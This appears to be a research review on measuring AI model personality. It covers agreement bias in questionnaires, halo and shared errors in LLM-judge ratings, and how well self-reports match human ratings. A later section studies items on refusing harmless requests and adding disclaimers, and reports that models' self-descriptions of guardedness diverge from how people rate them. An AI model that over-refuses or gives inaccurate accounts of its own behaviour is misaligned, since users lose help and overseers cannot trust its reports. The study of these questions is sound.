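Plisiecki and colleagues report no breakdown of items by keying and no correction for agreement bias. The first version lists the 15 items most strongly related to each end of the component. Items at the high end include "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" (0.82) and "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" (0.81). Items at the low end include "How I dress is important to me" (−0.82) and "I often act on the spur of the moment" (−0.74). The researchers originally interpreted the component as a contrast between rich inner experience and outward reactions to events.

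But nine of the 15 low-end items come from a single questionnaire on impulses and rewards, whose published scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). Two more come from a well-being questionnaire that also runs from agreement to disagreement. If the researchers kept the published scales, a higher number on these items meant stronger disagreement. In that case, the supposed contrast largely disappears, because the models at the low end were rejecting statements about impulsiveness and worry, and the models at the high end were accepting them along with the statements about overwhelming emotion.

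The remaining items at the low end mostly describe calm and self-control, such as "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated when things are not going smoothly" (−0.65). Agreement bias can't explain these items, because it would make models at the high end agree with them too.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues found the same imbalance after recoding all answers so that higher numbers meant agreement. They split the component into two dimensions. On the one concerned with distress and flaws, agreement raised the score for 226 clear items and lowered it for only 14. Scores on this dimension correlated at 0.89 with an index of acquiescence. But with so few reversed items, the correlation could reflect agreement bias, a consistent self-description as distressed, or both.

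The 0.91 for the desirability questionnaire is ambiguous for similar reasons. It refers to that questionnaire's first factor, not to the usual count of implausibly virtuous answers. One of the questionnaire's items, "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion", has the strongest positive correlation of any item with the component (0.83). The usual scoring counts agreement with it as self-flattery, so if the component ran simply from approved to disapproved answers, the item should be at the low end, with calm and self-control.

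### Evidence for a second dimension

An earlier study, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), found that the latent structure in models' questionnaire answers was largely arbitrary and very different from that of humans. The structure in the 45 questionnaires also differs from the human one, but it is not arbitrary. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues repeatedly split the 50 models into random halves and compared the components from each half. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.77 for the first component, 0.48 for the second and 0.21 for the third. Between the neutral and functional-analog framings, the similarities for the same three components were 0.88, 0.68 and 0.36.

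They therefore kept two dimensions and rotated them to make each easier to interpret. Dimension A covers felt distress, loss of control, flaws and claims that break social norms, such as "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Dimension B covers warmth, absorption in stories, inner dialogue and meaning in life. The two correlated at only 0.13 across the original models. They then wrote new scales for both dimensions and gave them to the 41 models that were still available. Four models show how the scores can diverge, on a scale from 0 to 1:

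| Model | A: distress and flaws | B: warmth and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small | 0.59 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score very low on self-reported distress, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro scores high on self-reported warmth and meaning in its inner life. Most items on both scales are forward-keyed, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers can't by itself explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.09 on distress and 0.86 on inner life.

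The researchers wrote three versions of the scales, each with different sentences. The same dimension correlated at 0.84 across versions, and different dimensions at 0.27. The distinction therefore does not depend on a few particular sentences, although all three versions rely on self-report.

In a second sample of 183 open-weight models, A and B correlated at 0.36, which fell to 0.03 after the researchers controlled for agreement bias. They measured the bias with two pairs of opposed statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores high. The index has only four items and may count some misreadings as agreement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that in several systems built to return answer probabilities, almost all of the apparent shift towards agreement came from reverse-keyed items. The systems' answers to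 forward-keyed items were closer to people's.

A and B are also less separate than their correlation of 0.03 suggests. A two-factor statistical model fitted the second sample better than a one-factor model, but the fit was only borderline and the two factors correlated at 0.83. A and B correlated at 0.63 among the 32 language models in that sample that the researchers reached through a hosted service, which were mostly the largest, and at 0.13 among those run with their own chat formats. So the number of dimensions that researchers find depends partly on which language models they include. The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models has five factors, which is another sign that the number can change with the items and models used.

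*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) reports two components of nearly equal size, but its data come from test questions rather than trait questionnaires. Twenty models answered 524 questions, then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli used these decisions to calculate six indices modelled on the validity scales that clinicians use to detect distorted answers. The indices include the share of wrong answers a model kept and the share of correct answers it withdrew. The first component accounted for 50.2% of the variance and mainly reflected withdrawing too many answers. The second accounted for 44.4% and reflected keeping and betting on wrong answers.

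The two tendencies seem to be separate, since a main index of one correlated at only −0.10 with a main index of the other. But the 94.6% total is weak evidence of how many dimensions the models' behaviour has, because the six indices overlap heavily. One pair correlates at 0.99 and another at 0.82, so a few components were bound to cover most of the variance.

One model, DeepSeek-R1, also accounts for roughly 70% to 85% of the variance in the withdrawal indices, because it scored 3.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above average in a sample of 20. Cacioli repeated the study's main comparison leaving out one model at a time, but does not report the same check for the components.

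### How far the low end resembles an assistant

Models at the low end of the first component claim little inner experience, deny flaws and describe themselves as calm and controlled. They sound like cautious AI assistants, and the human ratings support this description. A natural name for the component would be assistant-likeness, with the low end as the most assistant-like.

That label fits only part of the evidence. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues compared 67 models before and after instruction training. Scores on dimension B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. Scores on dimension A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large increases at some companies and large decreases at others. Instruction training therefore usually raises a model's self-reported warmth and meaning, both of which are lacking at the low end of the original component. Some of the change may come from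 the answer format, which had to be different for the versions without instruction training.

Dimension A fits the label better among large models. Among trained models, those with more parameters tended to admit less distress and fewer flaws (r = −0.42), but parameter count had almost no relation to these answers in untrained models (r = 0.11). The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, but it held in models from all 11 organisations in the sample. It suggests that companies teach their larger assistants to avoid such statements more consistently. The low end may therefore describe one kind of assistant, whose training discourages claims about its own feelings. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro are both assistants, yet they are nearly 12 units apart on the original component, whose full range is about 19.

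High scores on dimension A also don't establish that a model is claiming human experience. On the 226 distress items, the 12 highest-scoring models gave an average answer of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the midpoint, and 0.55 when asked to answer as a typical human. The 12 lowest-scoring models rose from 0.07 to 0.41. The highest-scoring models may have taken the neutral prompt as a request to answer like an ordinary person, since nothing in it told them to answer as an AI. When the prompt explicitly asked for the language model's functional analog, the models' order changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between their scores in the two framings.

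Neither study measured how closely each model resembles a default assistant. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest a link with a persona direction that other researchers have found in models' activations, but had no activation data to test it.

### Two accounts of questionnaire variance

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to directional response bias, while Plisiecki and colleagues explain their main component by what the items are about. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first method can misclassify effects of item content as response bias, and the second can do the reverse.

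A model that avoids claiming any inner life may reject "I worry about things" because it does not worry, and "I keep my cool" because it has no temper to control. Another model may accept both as descriptions of an inner life. The models differ in experiential self-attribution, but because this difference moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in the same direction, Meyer and colleagues' equation would count it as directional bias. Conversely, the two-stage analysis could turn a habit of choosing high numbers into a large first component.

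Four items from the follow-up's questionnaire illustrate what could distinguish the explanations. Each column shows how a stronger tendency would affect agreement with the item.

| Item | Agreement bias | Claiming inner experience | Admitting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My emotions often feel overwhelming, as if they are beyond my control" | More | More | More |
| "Even little things can make me happy" | More | More | Less |
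| "I tend to be lazy" | More | No change | More |
| "Even when no one would find out, I still follow the rules" | More | No change | Less |

All three tendencies have the same effect on statements like the first, which are common at the high end of the component. But no single tendency explains every item, so the component is probably a mixture of them. Models at the high end agree less that they stay calm, which fits admitting flaws but not agreement bias. They agree more that the people they work with are their friends, which fits agreement bias or claimed experience but not admitting flaws.

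Differences between the two studies may explain why one found so much bias and the other so much meaningful content. Meyer and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models, while the panel of 50 included many more of the large commercial models, which tend to be less biased. The instruments also differed. Questionnaires about mental imagery, bodily sensations and emotional control give models more occasions to accept or reject an inner life than ordinary Big Five items and gambles do.

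Experiential self-attribution can't explain everything that Meyer and colleagues found. The link between keying and consistency held across a set of measures that included gambles, and choosing the gamble labelled B involves no claim about feelings. Five models also gave a constant answer to all 300 personality items, which doesn't express a coherent view of an inner life.

A fixed habit of choosing high or low numbers can't easily explain the results under the human-simulation framing. On the follow-up's scales, the spread between models fell to 40% of its value under the neutral framing, although the response options were the same. A habit tied only to those options should have persisted when the role changed. The models could still have a habit that depends on the prompt, or one that matters mainly when they have no clear answer to give.

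The best available estimate of the overlap comes from the follow-up's 41 models. Dimension A correlated with the agreement index at 0.44 to 0.64, depending on the version of the questionnaire, so the two shared between 19% and 41% of their variance. These figures are probably too low, because an index of four items is unreliable. Only four of the 24 items on each of the A and B scales are reverse-keyed, so by the formula for partly balanced scales, two thirds of a model's directional bias remains in its score.

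The original answers are public, so researchers could run a stronger test without questioning more models. They could estimate each model's directional bias from the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in all 45 questionnaires, remove it from the answers, and repeat the component analysis with conventional trait scores. To avoid removing experiential self-attribution too, they would have to estimate the bias from items that aren't about inner life, such as those on political and moral attitudes.

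## Halo and shared scoring in ratings by language model judges

Judge ratings don't depend on what a model says about itself, so they avoid the response biases that affect questionnaires. But a judge can add shared variation through halo, where its overall impression of a reply influences every grade it gives. Models that write impressive replies will then score high on warmth, calm and caution.

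### How one reply becomes several scores

A judge's prompt contains the text to grade, a definition of each criterion and instructions for formatting the answer. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave each judge a user's request and two AI assistants' replies. The judge compared the replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it wrote a short justification and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion should count for that request and gave an overall verdict. The judge gave all six verdicts in a single answer.

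A language model generates each part of an answer based on the text before it, including any ratings it has already given. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tested whether earlier ratings affect later ones by having models rate four qualities of a summary in one answer, varying where coherence came in the order. The coherence ratings depended on the ratings before them.

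Grades from another source can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts with and without metadata that included an earlier score. Seven of the eight gave reliably lower scores when they saw the metadata. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the metadata reduced the overall effect.

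The definitions of different criteria can also overlap. In Feuer and colleagues' prompt, the definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher. A judge that follows this prompt will tend to favour short answers on both criteria.

A judge may also give higher scores for surface style, such as length or formatting, whatever the criterion. Checking the judge against existing labels may not expose this bias, because style predicts many of the labels too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public datasets used to validate judges, these predictors picked the preferred reply in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

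### Real correlation or halo

Criteria can correlate highly without halo, because good qualities often occur together. A more capable model, for example, will usually write replies that are both more correct and more complete.

One way to look for halo in model judges is to compare their ratings with people's. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that models' scores for different aspects of a text correlated much more strongly with each other than human ratings did. But random disagreement among human raters lowers the correlations between their ratings. Suppose two qualities truly correlate at 0.60. If half the variance in human ratings is noise, those ratings will correlate at only 0.30. If a tenth of the variance in a judge's ratings is noise, they will correlate at 0.54. The judge's correlation is much higher even though neither set of ratings has any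 halo.

Traits can also be related in the models themselves. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a model towards one trait also changed others. Known correlations between human traits partly predicted these side effects (a rank correlation of 0.32), which were more similar across the three models tested (0.69). If training for warmth also made a model more deferential, an accurate judge would rate it higher on both traits.

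### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. They first tested whether a judge's overall verdicts followed from its own verdicts on the five criteria. They converted all verdicts to numbers from 1 to 5 and predicted the overall score from a weighted sum of the criterion scores. A second version added squares and products of those scores, so that safety, for example, could count for more when a reply was incorrect. The table shows how much of the variance in overall verdicts the better version left unexplained.

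| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, its overall verdicts were therefore only weakly related to the grades it had just given. But unexplained variance does not detect halo, because a judge that first chose one reply as the better and then preferred it on every criterion would have none.

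Halo would appear as high correlations between criteria. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

However, real differences in ability could explain much of this result. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model released in 2022, to GPT-4. Replies from OPT-125M are probably less correct, less complete and worse written than replies from GPT-4, so even a perfect judge's ratings would be highly correlated. Comparing models with similar overall ability would be a better test.

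### Essay scores after allowing for quality

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real quality, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills, each worth up to 200 points. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between skills in the part of the scores that the model did not explain.

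Suppose the statistical model predicts 120 points for each of five skills on one essay, but a judge gives 160 for each, leaving residuals of +40. On another essay, the same judge may score every skill 40 points below the prediction. The residuals then correlate across skills because the judge has an overall opinion of each essay that the essay's estimated quality doesn't explain.

This residual correlation averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations between skills were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, mainly because students who are good at one writing skill tend to be good at others. Using the raw correlations to measure halo would greatly overstate it.

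The registered comparison with people used trained raters' scores for two sets of English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure by 0.116, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the people had scored different essays with different rubrics. In a later check, 11 judges scored the same English essays as the people, on the same qualities, and the result reversed:

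| Essays | Judges' residual correlations | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the human raters' residual correlations differed so much between the two analyses. They were at most 0.26 when the raters were analysed without the judges and at least 0.36 with them.

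The way the method estimates quality may explain the change. In the later check, 11 of the 13 raters were language models, so their scores largely determined each essay's estimated quality. An impression that all the judges shared would therefore count as quality, and a person who disagreed with it would seem to have more halo. The figure of 0.264 is similarly limited, because it captures the impressions that set one judge apart from the others but not an impression common to all 12.

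The judges also differed in severity, by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point total. If one judge grades every model, its severity biases all their scores alike, so it has little effect on correlations. Mixing judges can distort correlations more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If researchers graded some models with Sonnet 4.5 and the rest with Sonnet 4.6, the second group would score lower on every quality, and unrelated qualities would correlate.

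### Benchmarks that share a scoring format

Scores from separate tests can also share variation. Desai and colleagues examined this in their comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. They treated each pair of benchmarks as one observation and calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. They then used a regression to estimate how much more similar the rankings were when the two benchmarks shared a scoring format or a concept, in each case holding the other constant. The observations aren't independent, because each benchmark belongs to many pairs, so the researchers tested significance with a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks.

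They ran the regression with two ways of classifying formats:

| Formats distinguished | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge; anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |
| Language model judge; multiple choice; free response scored by exact match | 0.275 | 0.138 |

In the first regression, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings and a shared concept did not. In the second, both predicted similar rankings, but format had the larger coefficient.

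The 0.526 reflects more than the effect of sharing a judge, because the two-way classification treats benchmarks as sharing a format if both use a judge or if neither does. A multiple-choice reasoning test and an exact-match comprehension test therefore count as having the same format but different concepts. General ability probably makes their rankings similar, which would raise the format coefficient and lower the concept coefficient. The three-way classification avoids this mismatch, so 0.275 against 0.138 is the fairer comparison, although Desai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove the effect of general ability.

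Judged benchmarks also require the model to write free-form replies. One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the judged refusal tests. The judges may have caused this difference, or models may behave differently when they choose an option than when they write a reply. The study is good evidence that the measurement method affects rankings, but not that halo is the reason.

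Design features other than the judge can also affect how closely scores agree. In tests of social bias, scores from the race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed more closely than scores from different benchmarks measuring bias against the same group.

### Small edits to the quality being judged

A more direct test is to change the quality a judge is supposed to grade and see whether the grade changes. Chen and colleagues did this for one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In a claim such as "the method may improve performance in this basin", some edits widened the scope to all basins, and others removed "may" to make the claim more certain. Control edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order.

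Three people checked whether each edit had the intended effect, and the researchers kept the 246 of 288 overclaiming edits that a majority confirmed. Seven judges graded the original and edited claims on a scale. For each judge, the researchers set a cut-off at which at least 90% of the control edits left the verdict unchanged.

At these cut-offs, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of control edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after only 56.1% of them. Strengthening a quantifier changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%. The researchers had to drop the control edits that added length because people disagreed about whether those edits changed the claim, so the 94.5% doesn't show that the judges ignored length.

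Halo would produce this insensitivity, since removing one word hardly alters the overall impression of a text. But a judge could also miss the change because it grades coarsely or can't apply the criterion correctly. To isolate halo, researchers would have to edit one quality of a text and record its grades for other qualities too. If making a reply warmer also raised its grade for factual accuracy, that would be much clearer evidence of halo.

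### Rating one criterion at a time

A common remedy is to send a separate request for each criterion, so that the judge's earlier grades aren't in its context. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a grading tool that works this way. With three judges and five criteria, it makes 15 requests for each reply.

Sunkavalli tested scoring each skill in a separate request, using six cheaper judges and 125 essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This suggests that much of the judge-specific halo came from giving all the scores together.

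Scoring each criterion in a separate request does not remove everything that the scores share. When Feuer and colleagues had a judge grade correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. The stable ranking could reflect real differences in ability. It could also come from an overall impression that the judge forms again in every run, because it reads the same replies each time.

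Judges can also make the same mistakes as one another when they grade each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human labels on data from seven benchmarks. Some of the judges were ordinary language models, and others were classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. On every dataset with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. For essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The overall pattern was the same whether the language models graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state, so some of the apparent shared errors could be reasonable readings of the text.

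### Why a panel keeps a bias that its members share

Researchers often average the grades of several judges so that their individual biases cancel. As with averaging across channels, this does not remove an impression that all the judges share. Suppose that two traits are unrelated and that, for each trait, 20% of the variance in a judge's grades comes from the trait, 40% from an impression that all judges share, 10% from an impression particular to that judge, and 30% from error. The two traits then correlate at 0.50 in one judge's grades, because both impressions affect the grades for both traits.

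Averaging nine such judges reduces the particular impressions and the errors to a ninth of their variance, with these results:

| | One judge | Average of nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from the trait | 20% | 31% |
| Share from the shared impression | 40% | 62% |
| Correlation between two unrelated traits | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The panel's grades are more reliable, but they separate the traits less well. Using a different judge for each trait would help a little, because the particular impressions would no longer affect both traits. The correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

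Studies of judges' errors suggest that the shared part is large. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is statistically equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise this number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

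Choosing judges from different companies does not necessarily help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels on pairs of replies for which the better one was known:

| Panel | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
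| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few errors but tended to make them on the same pairs. A panel that mixed strong and weak models was more independent but slightly less accurate than those three alone, so independence is not a sufficient reason to choose a panel.

These studies show that judges on a panel can agree because they make the same mistakes. For example, they might all rate a model as warm because they mistake the same polite phrases for warmth. The studies measure errors on questions with accepted answers, so the correlations are not estimates of halo.

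### Judged personality traits

Most of this evidence concerns answer quality, essays and benchmarks. A judge might distinguish warmth from caution more or less easily than it distinguishes correctness from completeness. Direct evidence on correlations among judged personality traits is scarce, and many validation studies do not test these correlations.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two judges' Big Five ratings of dialogues across 54 combinations of personality, role and style. The judges agreed moderately to strongly on each trait, although a shared halo would also produce agreement. The study interprets this result only as consistency between judges, not as evidence that people would give similar ratings.

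Comparing the judges with people is a stronger check. In *PERSONA* (2026), two judges' ratings of 200 replies correlated above 0.87 with the average ratings of three experts on all ten traits. The replies were chosen to cover a wide range of trait expression, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. Each trait also had only 60 expert ratings, or 20 replies rated by three experts, which implies that the experts rated each reply on a single trait. If so, their ratings can't show how different traits correlate within a reply.

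Contreras used human ratings as the main criterion because language model judges might share biases with one another. The persona study by Zhang and colleagues gives the closest evidence on separation between traits. In it, a judge graded free answers for six narrow traits. But the study's tests of discriminant validity combined these grades with self-reports and scenario choices, so they don't show how much halo there was in the judge's grades alone. To measure that, researchers would need several model judges and several people to rate the same replies on every trait, with each trait in a separate request.

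## Whether self-reports, judges, human raters and behaviour agree

A method factor that affects several channels should make their scores agree, even where they measure the trait badly, while a factor confined to self-reports should not. The Contreras study allows the most direct comparison because it has self-reports, human ratings, judge ratings and text counts for the same 25 models.

### A questionnaire about assistant behaviour

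Most earlier comparisons used questionnaires written for people. When the answers didn't match behaviour, models may have described themselves badly, or human traits may be the wrong way to describe models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and giving in to users. The items cover 12 topics, with 20 statements and 5 scenarios for each. The statements describe habits rather than feelings, and about half are reverse-keyed. In each scenario, the model chooses among four replies.

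A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that belonged clearly to one of them.

| Factor | Statements | What a high score is meant to show | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user and engages | Disagreeing |
| Deference | 26 | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | Disagreeing |
| Guardedness | 16 | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | Agreeing |
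| Boldness | 10 | Is original, confident and opinionated | Agreeing |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | Agreeing |

Contreras describes Responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the 12 topics, although the 29 statements in the published list come from only seven topics. Responsiveness accounts for 8.0% of the variance in the 240 statements, and the five factors together account for 31.2%.

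The last column of the table matters for the rest of the results because every statement in a finished scale counts in the same direction, although Contreras began with roughly balanced keying. A model's Responsiveness score rises when it rejects "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated", and also when it rejects "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". These statements are close to opposites, so a general tendency to disagree raises the score. Directional response bias therefore affects all five scales at full strength.

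The Deference scale may partly measure how strongly a model endorses favourable descriptions of itself. Many of its statements are flattering, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", and agreeing with them lowers a model's score. All 25 models scored below 2 on the five-point scale.

### More than one factor within self-report

In the factor analysis, Guardedness correlated with the other four factors at 0.09 or less. If one general factor determined how models described themselves, a model's caution should have been predictable from its other answers.

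The scale scores for Guardedness and Deference, however, correlate at −0.64 across models, probably because small links between the statements and other factors add up when many statements are averaged. Responsiveness and Boldness correlate at −0.63, and Responsiveness and Deference at 0.43. All three correlations have the sign that agreement bias would produce, given which scales count agreement and which count disagreement.

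Even so, a single factor can't explain the whole pattern. If one did, each correlation would be the product of two loadings. The Responsiveness–Boldness correlation times the Deference–Guardedness correlation would then equal Responsiveness–Deference times Boldness–Guardedness, because both products contain the same four loadings. The first product is 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40. Contreras reports that the seven remaining correlations are all 0.28 or smaller in absolute value, so the second product is at most 0.43 × 0.28 = 0.12. With 25 models these figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

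The scenario results suggest that self-report is not a single method of measurement. Models' scores on the statements and on the scenarios for the same topics correlated at −0.07 on average. The scenario scores are less reliable because each topic had only five scenarios, but a strong factor common to all self-reports should still have produced some agreement.

### How far the channels agree

The 20 everyday prompts included questions about how many litter boxes two cats need and whether to boil an expensive steak. People and judges rated each reply on five statements, one per factor. The Guardedness statement was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". A random half of the ratings used reversed wording, so a rater's tendency to agree should largely cancel out.

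The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the reliability of the human scores, which Contreras estimated by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half.

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
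| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Human raters and judges agree moderately well about which models are cautious, original or long-winded. Models' self-reports are nearly unrelated to human raters' scores, with an average correlation of 0.09. Even the upper end of the 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.18) is low.

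Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the weak agreement. The human scores are based on a median of 37 ratings per model, and two people often disagreed about the same reply. The maximum correlation that can be expected between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is between 0.55 and 0.78. Dividing each observed correlation by its maximum gives 0.26 for Responsiveness, 0.14 for Boldness and −0.18 for both Deference and Guardedness.

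Verbosity is a partial exception. Dividing its correlation of 0.40 by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The interval around the 0.40 is wide, from −0.18 to 0.70, but analysing each prompt separately also showed a positive relation in 13 of the 20. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Self-reports fail most clearly on guardedness. People rated it more reliably than any other quality and agreed best with the judges about it, so the models seem to differ in how much they hold back. Their self-descriptions don't reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average (by 2.0 standard deviations), while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above.

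However, a single rating statement is a narrow test of a scale with 16 or 26 items. The Guardedness scale, for example, includes being "more concerned with being accurate than with being agreeable", which has little to do with holding back. The prompts may also have given models few reasons to be cautious. On the four prompts Contreras wrote for Guardedness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35, but it was based on a median of seven ratings per model and its interval included zero.

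Human–judge agreement depends heavily on how different the rated texts are. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had experts and three judge models rate 20 narratives, 18 of them written by attention-deficit personas. The averaged ratings agreed at 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The personas were designed to differ strongly, whereas Contreras compared default assistants, which differ more subtly.

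### Counting words instead of asking raters

Software counts don't depend on anyone's impression. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with words per reply, 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and 0.35 with the number of offers of further help. The interval for the last correlation just excluded zero.

Contreras checked the counts against human ratings before relying on them. Human ratings of Verbosity correlated at 0.44 with word count and 0.41 with disclaimers, which supports both as measures. The count of refusal phrases failed the check, correlating at −0.42 with human ratings of Guardedness, perhaps because it included polite suggestions to see a professional. It therefore can't show whether self-reported caution predicts refusals.

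The judges' ratings of Verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, and Contreras concludes that judges rely on length much more than people do. But most of this difference could come from the small number of human ratings, which makes the human scores noisy and lowers their correlation with word count. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of the human scores' reliability to correct for this noise gives 0.79.

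### Testing a single common factor

Responsiveness is the only factor on which self-reports clearly agree with judges. If Contreras had used only judges, the correlation of 0.53 would have looked like good evidence that models describe this quality accurately. The human ratings make that doubtful. The three correlations can be used to test whether one common factor could underlie the self-reports, judge ratings and human ratings.

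Suppose that it does, and that whatever else affects each score is unrelated to the other two. Call the factor's loadings *a* for self-report, *j* for judges and *h* for humans, all positive. Then:

self-report and judges = *a* × *j*

humans and judges = *h* × *j*

self-report and humans = *a* × *h*

Multiplying the first two correlations gives *a* × *h* × *j*², where *j*² is the share of the judge scores' variance that comes from the factor, so it can't exceed 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two.

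For Responsiveness, the product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.32 using unrounded values, but the observed correlation is 0.18. For the two to match, the factor would have to account for about 170% of the variance in the judges' scores.

Random noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation for the shortfall. It lowers their correlations with self-reports and with judge ratings by the same proportion, so the inequality should still hold.

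The sample of 25 models is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single factor remains possible. A second test, of whether self-reports correlate more strongly with judges than with humans, gave an uncorrected *p* = 0.04, but Contreras notes that this would not be significant after correction across the five factors.

Noise also affects that second test more. Suppose people and judges were equally sensitive to whatever the self-reports capture, but the human scores had a reliability of 0.47 and the judges' scores had no noise. The expected correlation between self-reports and human scores would then be 0.53 × √0.47 = 0.36. The observed correlation of 0.18 is below that, but the gap is only about half as large as the gap between 0.18 and 0.53.

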